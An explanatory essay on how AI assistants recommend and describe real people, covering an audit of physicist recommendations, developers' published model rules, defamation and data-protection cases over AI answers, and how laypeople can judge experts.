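Researchers once worried, similarly, that search engines would make popular pages even more popular by ranking them first. Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues tested this in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (2006) by comparing websites' popularity with their traffic. Popular sites received far less traffic than the theory predicted. They attributed this to people searching for many different things, since a page that few would find with a general query can rank first for a narrow one.

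Much the same may be true of assistants. The feedback loop should be strongest for broad questions, which produce the same few famous names almost every time, and weaker for specific questions, whose answers might determine who gets a job or an invitation. But an assistant gives only a short list, while a search engine also offers further pages of results.

Fresh human data and filtering can also weaken the feedback loop. Riis cites studies in which models trained repeatedly on generated text remained stable when real data kept accumulating alongside it, or when someone verified the text before it was reused. For reputations, the equivalents might be prize committees that read the work, or reporters who look for sources they don't already know. It is hard to measure how independently these people still judge, since they may use assistants too.

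### Nobody has observed the full loop

No study has traced a personal reputation from a model's skewed answer through people's choices and new text to a later model's answer. Nobody has done this even for scholarly references, where the first link is well established. According to the blog post on Algaba's studies, nobody has shown that language models affect hiring, tenure or funding either.

Germain's hot-dog title is the closest example of a model's answer feeding back into its sources. Coverage of the title may have strengthened the claim, but that loop ran through live search and began with a deliberate hoax.

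The closest evidence from ordinary use is about ideas, not people. Qiu and colleagues studied real conversations with ChatGPT and found that the variety of concepts in users' messages fell after some new GPT versions were released and stayed lower, but rose in other cases. A new version can also attract different users or encourage new kinds of task, so the declines do not show that people were absorbing a model's views and feeding them back.

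To observe this loop for people, researchers would need records of the answers that dated versions of a model gave and of what others later wrote about the people it named. Simply comparing people the model named with people it left out would be misleading, because a rise in someone's fame could cause both the answers and the later coverage. Researchers could instead use the randomness in models' answers. Among scientists whom a model names about half the time, they could randomly choose which name each user's assistant gives, then check whether the chosen scientists gained more citations and whether later models answered questions about them more accurately.

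## What changes when users ask for a different list

A user unhappy with an assistant's list of experts can make the assistant's choices more random, ask for a more balanced list or turn on web search. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested all three in LLMScholarBench, a benchmark for models that recommend physicists. Each method changed the lists, but none improved both factuality and parity.

The 22 models tested included versions of DeepSeek, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. Most answered every request twice a day from 19 December 2025 to 18 January 2026, while the Gemini models answered from 7 to 16 October 2025. The five tasks came from the first Vienna audit and ranged from listing top experts to finding "statistical twins".

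Besides factuality, diversity and parity, the researchers measured how often models refused, how often they eventually produced a usable list, how many names they repeated within a list and how much the names overlapped between runs. They also measured connectedness, which is high when the listed people belong to one network of coauthors, and similarity, which is high when they have similar careers and publication records.

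### More randomness

Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, changes how much more often a model picks likely words than unlikely ones. If one word is r times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is r^(1/T) times as likely at a temperature of T. A word that is 100 times as likely as another at 1 is therefore only 10 times as likely at 2, so less familiar names should come up more often at a higher temperature.

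The names varied more from run to run at higher temperatures, but the new names belonged to much the same kinds of people. Diversity, parity and similarity barely changed between temperatures of 0 and 2. As the temperature rose, fewer answers were usable, and most models named fewer real physicists.

This is probably partly because models build many names from several fragments. A random choice at the first fragment may lead to a different physicist, but a random choice in the middle can turn a real name into an invented one. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022) had already reported a trade-off between diversity and factuality in generated text.

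Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, affected models differently. Llama 3 models produced usable lists up to a temperature of about 1 and then got much worse, while one Gemma model still produced them at 2. Mistral Medium 3 did best at 1.5, so a low temperature isn't always the better choice.

### Asking for a particular mix

The researchers next added conditions to the request for 100 leading physicists. For gender, they asked for only women, only men, only people with gender-neutral names, or an equal mix. They did the same for ethnic groups, asked for people with more or fewer than 1,000 citations, and tried a general request for a diverse list. The paper plots the effects without printing their sizes, so the results below mostly describe the direction of each effect.

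Asking for an equal gender mix raised gender diversity and lowered factuality, but left gender parity about the same. The parity score can stay the same even when the lists change a lot, because a list with too few women can score the same as one with too many.

Asking for only women lowered factuality more than any other gender request. It also lowered parity, which was unavoidable because in a field with 20 per cent women, a list of only women scores 0.2 and a list of only men scores 0.8. Asking for only men changed little, probably because the ordinary lists were already mostly men.

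Among the requests for one ethnic group, the request for Black physicists reduced factuality most. Asking for people with fewer than 1,000 citations also reduced it. The general request for diversity raised gender diversity but did not reliably increase variety in ethnicity or prominence. Users who want a particular kind of variety therefore have to ask for it specifically, and even then other kinds may not improve.

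Adding conditions also led to more refusals, and a larger share of them cited ethics. The ethnicity prompts asked for physicists with, for example, "perceived Black names", and one model objected that names do not reliably indicate someone's background. Models might have refused less often if the prompts had asked for Black physicists instead.

The refusal counts are rough. The software identified refusals by searching for words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "because", and several of the published examples look like a model's working notes rather than a refusal to the user. Models often refused once and then answered when asked again. When they were asked for the top five experts, 36 per cent of attempts counted as refusals, but 98 per cent of requests eventually produced a usable list.

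### Why less prominent names go wrong

Factuality also varied between requests that did not specify gender or ethnicity. The table gives averages for the 22 models. The last column shows scores for whether the people recommended matched the requested subfield, decade or career stage.

| Request | Names that match a real author | People who fit the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 experts | 95% | – |
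| Top 100 experts | 86% | – |
| Active in the 1950s | 97% | 77% |
| Active in the 2000s | 89% | 77% |
| Condensed matter physics | 90% | 59% |
| Physics education research | 82% | 48% |
| Senior physicists | 90% | 80% |
| Early-career physicists | 73% | 15% |

The twins task, which asked for someone similar to a given physicist, followed the same pattern. When the physicist was famous, 81 to 87 per cent of the names were real, compared with 62 to 69 per cent when the physicist was chosen at random.

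The likely reason is that a model asked for 50 women physicists soon runs out of names it can easily recall but still has to add more. A common first name followed by a common surname fits the pattern of the list whether or not a physicist by that name exists. The model can also put a real person on the wrong list, such as a senior professor on an early-career list, or repeat a name. In the lists of 100, about 18 per cent of entries were duplicates. If 86 per cent of the remaining names were real, a full list contained about 70 different physicists.

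Some of the apparent errors may come from how the audit checked names. The American Physical Society's records end in 2020, so the audit would probably count a physicist who first published in 2022 as invented. This affects early-career researchers most. It may also affect women more than men, because women's share of authors has risen in many fields.

The audit also counted a name as real if it matched any author's full name, even when several people shared it. Most authors in the records are men, so an invented man's name is more likely to match someone by chance. Both problems would exaggerate the drop in factuality when users ask for women. They probably don't explain all of it, because models also recognise less prominent people less often when users supply the name.

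### Adding web search

Search should help with people a model can't recall. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and found that factuality stayed about the same or rose slightly. These models had little room to improve, because 90 and 91 per cent of the names they gave were already real without search. Search might have helped one of the Qwen models much more, since only 63 per cent of its names were real.

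In the preprint's detailed results, Flash produced usable lists less often with search in every task, as did Pro in nearly every task. The names also usually varied more from run to run with search. The abstract nevertheless concludes that search mainly improves technical quality.

Search also reduced the lists' gender and ethnic diversity, and the people named had slightly more similar careers, while parity stayed mostly stable. The researchers suggest this is because senior scholars and those in developed countries tend to be more visible online. This is plausible, but they did not test it by examining the pages behind each list.

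Search had a clearer benefit for one kind of nonsensical request. No physicist has a research record similar to Emmanuel Macron's, so a model asked for his "twin" should decline. Without search, models refused about four-fifths of attempts to get a politician's twin, but about half of these requests produced a list on at least one attempt. With search, Gemini Pro refused nonsensical twin requests more often, but Flash did not.

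On lists of 100 experts, asking for balance raised diversity and parity less with search than without it, and reduced factuality more. When the request was for people with few citations, adding search made the people named more alike and reduced their gender and ethnic diversity. Search can therefore shift a list back towards the people who are easiest to find online, even when the user has asked for others.

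### Is the conflict unavoidable?

Espín-Noboa and Méndez conclude that the tension between factuality and parity "appears structural" within their tests and that prompts and settings alone can't resolve it. Their conclusion is narrower than the claim that accurate lists must be unrepresentative, and their own data are evidence against that broader claim.

DeepSeek's two models had the highest parity for both gender and ethnicity. They were also at or near the top for factuality, as 93 and 91 per cent of the names they gave were real. Across all 22 models, the published averages for factuality and gender parity have a weak positive correlation of about 0.2. The broader totals in the later audit by Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues show a similar relationship.

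However, comparing models can't rule out a conflict between the two measures within each model. A model that can recall more physicists may do better than other models on both measures but still become less factual when a user asks for people it recalls less well, as happened when the researchers asked for balance.

The conflict arises because models can't recall the names of enough real women, not because too few exist. Even if women made up only 14 per cent of the 468,090 authors in the society's records, as they do in condensed matter physics, there would be about 65,000 women to choose from, and a balanced list of 100 needs 50. The conflict should therefore ease as models' recall improves.

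Other prompts might also cause fewer errors. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) reports that a method for making answers more varied left GPT-4o mini's accuracy almost unchanged and lowered that of GPT-4o and a Llama model by around 5 per cent. But the accuracy test used school mathematics problems, which don't require a model to recall little-known people. The scholar audit did not test whether asking for ten women instead of 50 would avoid most of the errors.

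### Starting from records or criteria

A system that doesn't rely on a model's memory could avoid much of the problem. Espín-Noboa and Méndez recommend having a model propose candidates, software match each one to a record, and the system keep the evidence for every name. They also suggest adapting models with scholarly knowledge graphs, databases that link researchers to their papers, coauthors and institutions.

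Checking names after the model has proposed them removes invented people, but it can't add anyone the model left out. Searching the records first can include those people. If a user wants an early-career researcher in Europe who studies how students learn physics, the assistant could search a database for people who work in Europe, first published within the last ten years and have several papers in that field. It would then choose from everyone who qualified, including people whose names it could not have recalled.

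The choice could still be skewed. If the assistant sorted the results by citations, it would reproduce the pages of men that Espín-Noboa found on Google Scholar. Databases also mix up people who share a name and leave out experts who don't publish. They are more useful for confirming that someone exists and works on a subject than for ranking people by ability.

Users could get a more suitable ranking by settling their criteria before asking for names. For example, a ranking by lifetime citations is the wrong one for a conference organiser who wants recent work and a lively speaker. Stated criteria also let users check whether each person meets them. However, some criteria, such as a minimum of 1,000 citations, can still favour people who are already prominent.

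Criteria also need to affect whom the model selects. In Gillani and Baig's doctor experiment, making the model write its reason before its choice made little difference. A model that lists sensible criteria and then names people from memory may therefore name much the same people as it would without them. Using the criteria as filters in a database search would have a more predictable effect, but LLMScholarBench did not test this.

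### Should developers correct the skew?

With good enough records, a developer could fill a list with real people in almost any proportion, but would then have to decide which proportion to aim for, if any.

An assistant could aim to mirror the qualified population. If a fifth of the people qualified to give a talk are women, about a fifth of its recommendations would be women over many requests. Under this rule, the assistant adds no skew of its own, and outsiders can check whether it has succeeded. The rule also limits how far a developer's politics can shape the lists.

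But someone has to define who is qualified, and the usual definitions rely on publications and citations, which may already reflect unequal treatment. When models' lists matched the mostly male comparison group used by Tian and colleagues, a supporter of mirroring could call that a success, while a critic could say the models had reproduced an unfair record.

A short list also can't mirror the makeup of a field. If a group makes up 2 per cent of the field, a random choice of five people will include someone from it about one time in ten. An assistant that rounded the group's share of each list to the nearest whole person would never include anyone from it. An assistant can therefore mirror the field only across many answers, with some randomness in each, and no single user could tell whether it was doing so.

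Models may also fail to follow proportions that they can state. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* compared models' estimates of who usually fills a role with the media the models generated, and found that the two did not match.

Supporters of deliberately widening exposure would give less prominent people more than their current share of mentions. They can argue that, if recommendations feed back into the record, an assistant that merely copies today's record helps preserve past advantages. Users may also lose little when many candidates are about equally good.

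The main objection to adjusting the list is that the user asked for a good expert, not for help with the developer's social aims. A hidden adjustment could mislead a patient who assumes that the first surgeon on the list is there because of her results. The adjustment also doesn't help real women if the model fills the extra places with invented ones.

Correcting for a lack of diversity can introduce errors, as image generators have shown. Computer Weekly reports that Google temporarily suspended Gemini's image generator after it depicted American founding fathers and Nazi soldiers as people of colour. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that prompts for diversity made pictures of historical events less accurate. The comparison with lists of experts is imperfect, because the founding fathers were specific people, whereas a request for five good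 physicists has many correct answers. A developer can widen that list without including anything false, as long as the people are real and qualified.

Espín-Noboa told Computer Weekly, "We believe that agency should be on the user, not on the LLM." Her colleague Daniele Barolo described their goal as a tool that lets people choose which issues matter to them. A prize committee and a teacher looking for a classroom speaker have different needs, and with this approach the developer doesn't have to impose one idea of fairness on both.

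Leaving the choice to users is a good rule for people who know what they want, but many users will never state a preference, so the developer still has to choose a default. People may also accept that default too readily. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues cite an experiment in which people followed biased AI hiring recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time. Even when users do ask for a different list, the request helps only if it works, and the general request for diversity mostly did not.

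The remaining position is that an assistant should rank on merit alone. It is most persuasive when the stakes are high and someone has measured the results. A patient who needs a difficult operation wants the surgeon with the best outcomes for similar patients, and can reasonably object if the assistant considers anything else. A strict merit rule would also remove some favouritism, including the advantage that female names gave otherwise identical doctors in Gillani and Baig's experiment.

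For most requests, nobody has a direct measure of merit, so the assistant has to use citations, ratings or reputation. A ranking meant to ignore fame may therefore still depend on it. Even a perfect measure would leave near-ties, as in Merton's problem of the 41st chair. Choosing at random among people who are about equally suitable would serve the user almost as well and would stop the most famous from getting every recommendation.

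## Developers' rules and the law on statements about real people

A developer that wanted its assistant to stop favouring famous people could say so in its published rules. The existing rules about real people mostly deal with other problems, such as false accusations, insults and the disclosure of private phone numbers. The law similarly offers remedies to people harmed by false statements, but much less to a qualified surgeon whom an assistant never mentions.

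### OpenAI's Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the Model Spec, its rules for its models, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, which, read broadly, could cover people an assistant leaves off a list.

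*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should approach questions objectively unless a user asks it to take a side, and should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so the rules are better evidence of what the company wants than of how ChatGPT behaves.

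In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Model Spec with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. One change is that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on using its strictest rules, which neither users nor developers can override, to prevent breaches of the law and the exposure of private personal information.

The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), has several rules that bear on statements about people.

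| Subject | Rule in the October 2025 version | Can users or developers override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Withhold private or sensitive information about people, even if it is online | No |
| Fairness | Show no preference based on demographic details or protected traits, unless law or context requires it | No |
| Objectivity | Use reliable sources and give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence | Yes, explicitly |
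| Abuse | Avoid gratuitous abuse of individuals | Yes, explicitly |
| Uncertainty | Express doubt when it should affect what the user does | Yes, even by implication |

The privacy rule still allows answers about public figures if the information is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. An assistant should give out a mayor's office number, for example, but not her personal one. It should also cite a source for personal details when it can.

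The Spec ranks a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking works well for whether a surgeon holds a licence, but it is harder to apply to who the best surgeon is, because no agreed answer exists. Under the Spec, the assistant should present its opinions as subjective rather than uncertain.

The Spec covers defamation indirectly. Its list of possible errors includes sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person, which social media might then amplify. That example does not include inaccurate praise, but the general rule against misleading users would cover praise that the assistant had reason to think false.

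The fairness rule comes with an example that resembles an audit. A user submits the same proof of Pythagoras' theorem twice, once as Mike and once as Maria, and the assistant should give both the same score. By that standard, the small advantage that Gillani and Baig found for doctors with female names is a fault. But identical proofs are an easy case, and Mowshowitz criticises many of the new version's examples because their answers are too obvious to help with hard ones. A harder example would compare two surgeons with similar results, one of them much better known.

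Fame is not a protected trait, so the ban on demographic preferences doesn't cover it. The same rule also requires the assistant to ignore irrelevant details, which might include fame when it is unrelated to the user's needs.

In another example in the 2025 version, a user asks for estate agents in Plano, Texas, and the approved answer offers those "who seem to have the most online presence". OpenAI included the example to show that an assistant shouldn't refuse such requests on privacy grounds, so it is weak evidence of a policy on ranking. The assistant does at least tell the user how it chose the agents. The same names under the heading "the best agents in Plano" could be much more misleading.

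The objectivity rule could also favour prominent people if an assistant applied it to them. It makes sense to give scientific theories attention in proportion to their acceptance. But an assistant that gave physicists attention in proportion to their existing reputations would reproduce any skew in the record.

Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can also override this rule. The 2025 Spec lets them give an assistant a fixed point of view, so a hospital could presumably have its chatbot promote its own doctors, as long as this didn't break OpenAI's rules on deception. In ChatGPT itself, third-party customisation must not introduce "biases or omissions" that undermine users' ability to form their own opinions.

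### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies to the company's general-access models, but some specialised models don't fully fit it. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as more about character and virtue. Under the constitution, Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and avoid even white lies. Calling someone "widely regarded as the leading expert" without evidence would violate this standard, as would an unfounded accusation. The standard concerns what Claude asserts, so a list of ten real, qualified people who are all famous would meet it if they were described accurately.

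Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app are closer to a list of harms to avoid. They cover factual errors that could seriously damage someone's health, safety or finances. The guidelines could therefore apply to an invented qualification for a surgeon, but would not apply to a preference for famous physicists.

xAI has an acceptable use policy, which forbids users to violate people's privacy, and since May 2025 it has published system prompts for Grok. The prompts are more informative about what Grok should do, but xAI can change them quickly, as it did after Grok consulted Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own.

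### What counts as defamation

In American law, a defamatory statement is a false statement of fact that harms the subject's reputation and is communicated to someone other than the subject. The speaker must also have been at fault to some degree. A false statement that Dr Smith lost her licence for operating while drunk could be defamatory, but a statement that she is not among the best surgeons in Boston almost certainly could not.

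US defamation law generally requires prominent people to prove a higher degree of fault than private people. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and the cases that followed it, public officials and public figures have had to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Private people usually need to show only negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. Rules differ in other countries. In England, for example, a defendant who relies on truth as a defence has to prove it.

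Opinions usually fall outside defamation because nobody can prove them false. But in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled that a speaker can't escape liability for a false factual claim by putting "I think" in front of it. If an assistant ranks a surgeon last and adds that patients have sued her eleven times, the number of lawsuits is a factual claim that a court can check.

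Courts have treated rankings and ratings as opinions even when software produced them. In *Browne v. Avvo* (2007), lawyers in Seattle sued a website that scored lawyers on a scale of 1 to 10. The judge dismissed the case because a score depends on which facts the site counts and how much weight it gives them, so no one can show that a score should have been higher. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a company sued Google for lowering its PageRank, and the court held that PageRank was Google's opinion of a website's significance. A language model's bare list of "leading physicists" looks very similar to these ratings, although neither case involved a language model.

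### Lawsuits over AI answers

The table covers the main cases over statements by AI systems. It dates each stage because the open cases may have moved since.

| Case | Alleged false statement | Main legal question | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* (Georgia) | A lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement | Would a reader take the answer as fact, and was OpenAI at fault? | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
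| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* (Minnesota) | The state's attorney general was suing a solar company | Is Google liable for a false AI Overview? | Open, late 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* (Delaware) | An activist took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 | Is Meta liable for its chatbot's answers? | Settled, August 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* (Delaware) | The same activist faced accusations of sexual assault, among other claims | Can he show fault, and that anyone believed the answers? | Google asked for dismissal, November 2025 |
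| *Battle v. Microsoft* (Maryland) | An aerospace expert was a convicted terrorist | Must the dispute go to arbitration? | Sent to arbitration, October 2024 |
| *Campact v. xAI* (Hamburg) | A German campaign group received public money | Is xAI responsible for Grok's statement? | Preliminary injunction against xAI, September 2025 |

*Walters* is the most informative American ruling. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit brought by a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT instead described an invented lawsuit in which the foundation accused Mark Walters, a radio host with no connection to the real case, of stealing its money. Riehl soon found that the summary was false and never published it.

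The judge gave three separate reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favour. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, since ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors and had responded that it couldn't open the document. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, nor had he met the higher standard that applied to him as a public figure. Finally, he was not entitled to damages because he had suffered no actual loss.

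The first and third reasons depend heavily on Riehl's scepticism, so they might not hold if a patient had believed an invented malpractice case and avoided a surgeon because of it. The ruling also comes from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

*Wolf River Electric* could therefore be a stronger test. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not this one. The company says customers cancelled contracts after reading Google's summary, which would be evidence that people believed the summary and that it caused a loss. If the court treats Wolf River as a private figure rather than a public one, the company will probably have to prove only negligence.

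It is also unsettled whether Section 230, the US law that protects websites from most liability for what other people post, covers text that a model writes. An AI Overview, for example, draws on other people's pages but may contain a false statement that appears on none of them.

Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, settled with Meta and agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. The settlement produced no ruling on whether Meta was liable. His suit against Google concerns answers from several of its models. Google replied that he had used developer tools to provoke errors and had not identified anyone the answers had misled.

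*Battle* shows how language models can harm someone by mixing up people with similar names, a known weakness. Microsoft's Bing combined information about Jeffery Battle, an aerospace expert, with information about Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Each fact was true of one of the two men, as in the merged biographies that researchers have produced using ambiguous names from Wikipedia. The court sent the dispute to arbitration, so it did not decide whether such a mixture is defamatory.

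### The European duty of accuracy

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. A person can seek this remedy without proving defamation or harm to her reputation.

The best-known complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway who asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. These details made the story more believable and harder to dismiss as being about someone else.

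In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely called a murderer. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output, adjust the model to prevent similar errors and pay a fine. By then, ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the claim. The group argued that the false information might remain inside the model and that a general warning about mistakes does not satisfy the duty of accuracy. The complaint was still open at the end of 2025.

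A model is harder to correct than a database because it has no entry on Holmen to edit. In an earlier complaint from April 2024, noyb objected that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block information about the person but could not correct the date.

The duty of accuracy covers flattering errors too. If an assistant credits a physicist with a prize she never won, that claim is inaccurate personal data. But the right to demand a correction belongs to her, and she may have little reason to use it. An opinion, such as calling her "brilliant", may also be her personal data, because the EU's highest court held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on a candidate are the candidate's personal data. She could ask for corrections to the facts behind the opinion, but would struggle to prove the opinion itself inaccurate.

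### Unearned praise

Excessive praise mainly hurts the user who relies on it and the competitors who lose work. Neither can normally sue for defamation, because the statement isn't about them.

Consumer law offers more, at least when someone has planted the praise to make money. A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans businesses from creating, buying or selling fake reviews, including those written by AI. US businesses can also sue competitors over false claims in commercial advertising. Both could apply to a clinic that paid for invented testimonials, even if patients saw the claims only through an AI assistant. They apply less clearly when a model praises a doctor too highly because of its training, since nobody has paid for or written an advertisement.

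European law bans hiding payments for a higher position in search results. It also requires online marketplaces to tell consumers the main factors behind a ranking of offers. A similar duty for assistants would make the disclosure in OpenAI's estate agent example compulsory. It is doubtful whether an assistant that recommends estate agents counts as a marketplace. These rules also protect people buying goods and services, so they wouldn't help someone looking for a physicist to speak at a conference.

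### The people left out

A person whom an assistant never names has no false statement to complain about. Data protection law gives people a right to have incomplete data completed, which might get a missing qualification added to a profile, but it doesn't give them a right to be recommended.

Discrimination law comes closest to covering a model's failure to recommend someone. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment agencies to "fail or refuse to refer" someone for a job because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who asks an assistant for candidates is using it somewhat like an employment agency.

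A court considered part of this question in *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a job applicant claimed that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024, the judge rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but let the case continue on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers who used the software. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated. An assistant that suggests names from memory also affects hiring less directly than software that rejects applications.

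Such a claim would be hard to prove. A woman missing from a list of five usually won't know that anyone asked for one, and she can't tell whether her sex made a difference. She would need evidence like that from the audits of doctors and job applicants.

Preferring famous people is lawful in itself, but American employment law allows challenges to neutral practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, unless the employer can show that the practice is job-related and necessary. A recruiter that considered only highly cited researchers, and so excluded most women in a field, might have to defend that choice. The argument is much weaker outside employment, and a patient is free to choose a surgeon for their fame.

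These differences give developers a stronger legal reason to prevent false accusations than to find overlooked experts, and the easiest way to prevent an accusation is to stop naming the person. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to print certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely described him as having been imprisoned for bribery. Another was Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of internet law. While his name was blocked, ChatGPT couldn't recommend him to someone looking for an expert in his field.

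## How an assistant should answer when it cannot verify a reputation

An assistant's responses can range from blocking a name altogether, as ChatGPT did with Zittrain's, to naming the most famous person available, perhaps with no evidence except fame. Several options lie between these extremes, and the best one depends on how much of the claim the assistant can check.

### Four claims in one

A sentence like "Dr Patel is the best knee surgeon in Leeds" combines four claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

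| Claim | For a surgeon | What an assistant with search can check |
|---|---|---|
| Who the person is | Which Dr Patel, at which hospital | Usually all of it, if the user supplies a detail that separates her from namesakes |
| What the record shows | Licence, specialty, number of operations, patients' results | Licence and specialty in most places, results much less often |
| What others say | Ratings, awards, colleagues' opinions | Who said it and when, but not whether they were right |
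| What follows about quality | She would do this operation better than other surgeons would | Very little, unless comparable results exist |

Without search, an assistant can only repeat what it learned in training. It may write, for example, that colleagues admire Dr Patel when the praise came from her hospital's brochure. With search, it can trace the praise to its source, but that only confirms that somebody praised her. The usual mistake is to treat praise as proof of quality, as in "patients rate her 4.9, so she is the best choice".

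Models also tend to answer without asking whom or what the user means. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions, first in full and then with the key detail missing. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer in only 33.7 per cent of cases. When they did answer, they were wrong 52 per cent of the time, compared with 39.1 per cent for the full questions. Only 5.7 per cent of those answers mentioned the gap or stated what the model had assumed.

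The models had instructions to be concise, which may have discouraged them from asking. The questions were general knowledge and exam questions, not requests for a surgeon, but "the best surgeon for this operation near me" is also missing information if the assistant doesn't know the operation or the place. So is any question about a person with a common name.

### How a layperson can judge an expert

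In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how someone with no knowledge of a subject can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He distinguished real experts, who know many more truths about a subject than most people and can apply them to new questions, from "reputational" experts, who are widely believed to be experts whether or not they are. An assistant may know a lot about surgery, but it has never seen Dr Patel operate, so it is mostly in the layperson's position when judging her skill.

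Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to judge experts, including the experts' own arguments. A layperson often can't judge technical claims directly, but may notice that one expert keeps answering the other's objections while the other doesn't respond to theirs. Goldman warned that quick, smooth replies may only show skill at debating. An assistant has an advantage over most laypeople because it can read the technical papers, but the models in Alharbi's study missed most of the errors planted in papers. Arguments are also less useful for judging a surgeon, whose ability is partly manual.

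Interests and biases are often easier to check. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. An assistant can look up who paid for a study, or notice that a clinic wrote the press release that ranks it first.

Qualifications and ratings by other experts are another kind of evidence, though qualifications, like registers of licensed doctors, mainly help to exclude impostors.

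Goldman thought that past success might be the best evidence. Judging it seems to require the knowledge that a layperson lacks, but Goldman pointed out that laypeople can sometimes check a claim later even if they couldn't assess it when it was made. Few people today could work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Similarly, a patient who can't judge a surgical plan can tell afterwards whether her knee works.

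Surgeons' results are the closest equivalent for the request in this section, but an assistant has to read them carefully. Suppose two surgeons each perform 50 operations a year and have a true complication rate of 4 per cent. In any year, each has about a 13 per cent chance of having no complications and a 14 per cent chance of having four or more, so one could look excellent and the other alarming through luck alone. A surgeon who accepts sicker patients will also have worse figures than an equally good one who turns them away.

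Applying these tests can take expertise. Goldman ended by asking what kinds of "communicational intermediaries" could help laypeople trust experts for good reasons instead of blindly. An assistant could be such an intermediary if it shows the evidence along with its verdict.

### When many voices count as one

The remaining kind of evidence is agreement among experts, and Goldman's analysis of it matters most for assistants. Let H be the claim that Dr Patel is an excellent surgeon, and let X and Y be the events that two sources call her excellent. The strength of their combined support is

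[P(X given H) ÷ P(X given not H)] × [P(Y given X and H) ÷ P(Y given X and not H)]

The first bracket is how many times more likely the first source is to praise her if the claim is true than if it is false. The second bracket is the same ratio for the second source, given that the first has already praised her. If the second source would be just as likely to copy the first whether or not the praise was deserved, the second bracket equals 1 and the copy adds no evidence. Goldman's examples of such sources are a guru's devoted followers and people who pass on a rumour.

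Suppose Dr Patel has a 20 per cent chance of being excellent, and each source is twice as likely to praise her if she is excellent as if she is not. Praise from one source raises the chance to 33 per cent. Praise from three independent sources raises it to 67 per cent, but if two of the three copied the other, it stays at 33 per cent.

The material that assistants search is often copied. Directories import the same profile, and local news sites print the same press release. Yang and Menczer's results on news sites suggest that asking several assistants is also a weak check. An assistant should therefore try to count the original sources of an opinion instead of the pages that repeat it. For example, the opinions of two anaesthetists who worked with Dr Patel at different hospitals are better evidence than the same profile in 20 directories.

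For the same reason, a majority can be less credible than a minority. Goldman's example is that if creationists depended more than evolutionary scientists on a few leaders for their opinions, outnumbering the scientists would not make the creationists more believable than them.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent sources is not true in general, and that its formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Copying could carry some information if the copier chose carefully whom to copy, unlike a directory that imports every profile it can find. For example, if a family doctor always follows one colleague's referrals because that colleague's earlier choices turned out well, the doctor's agreement is some evidence that the colleague is reliable.

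### Too little credit and too much

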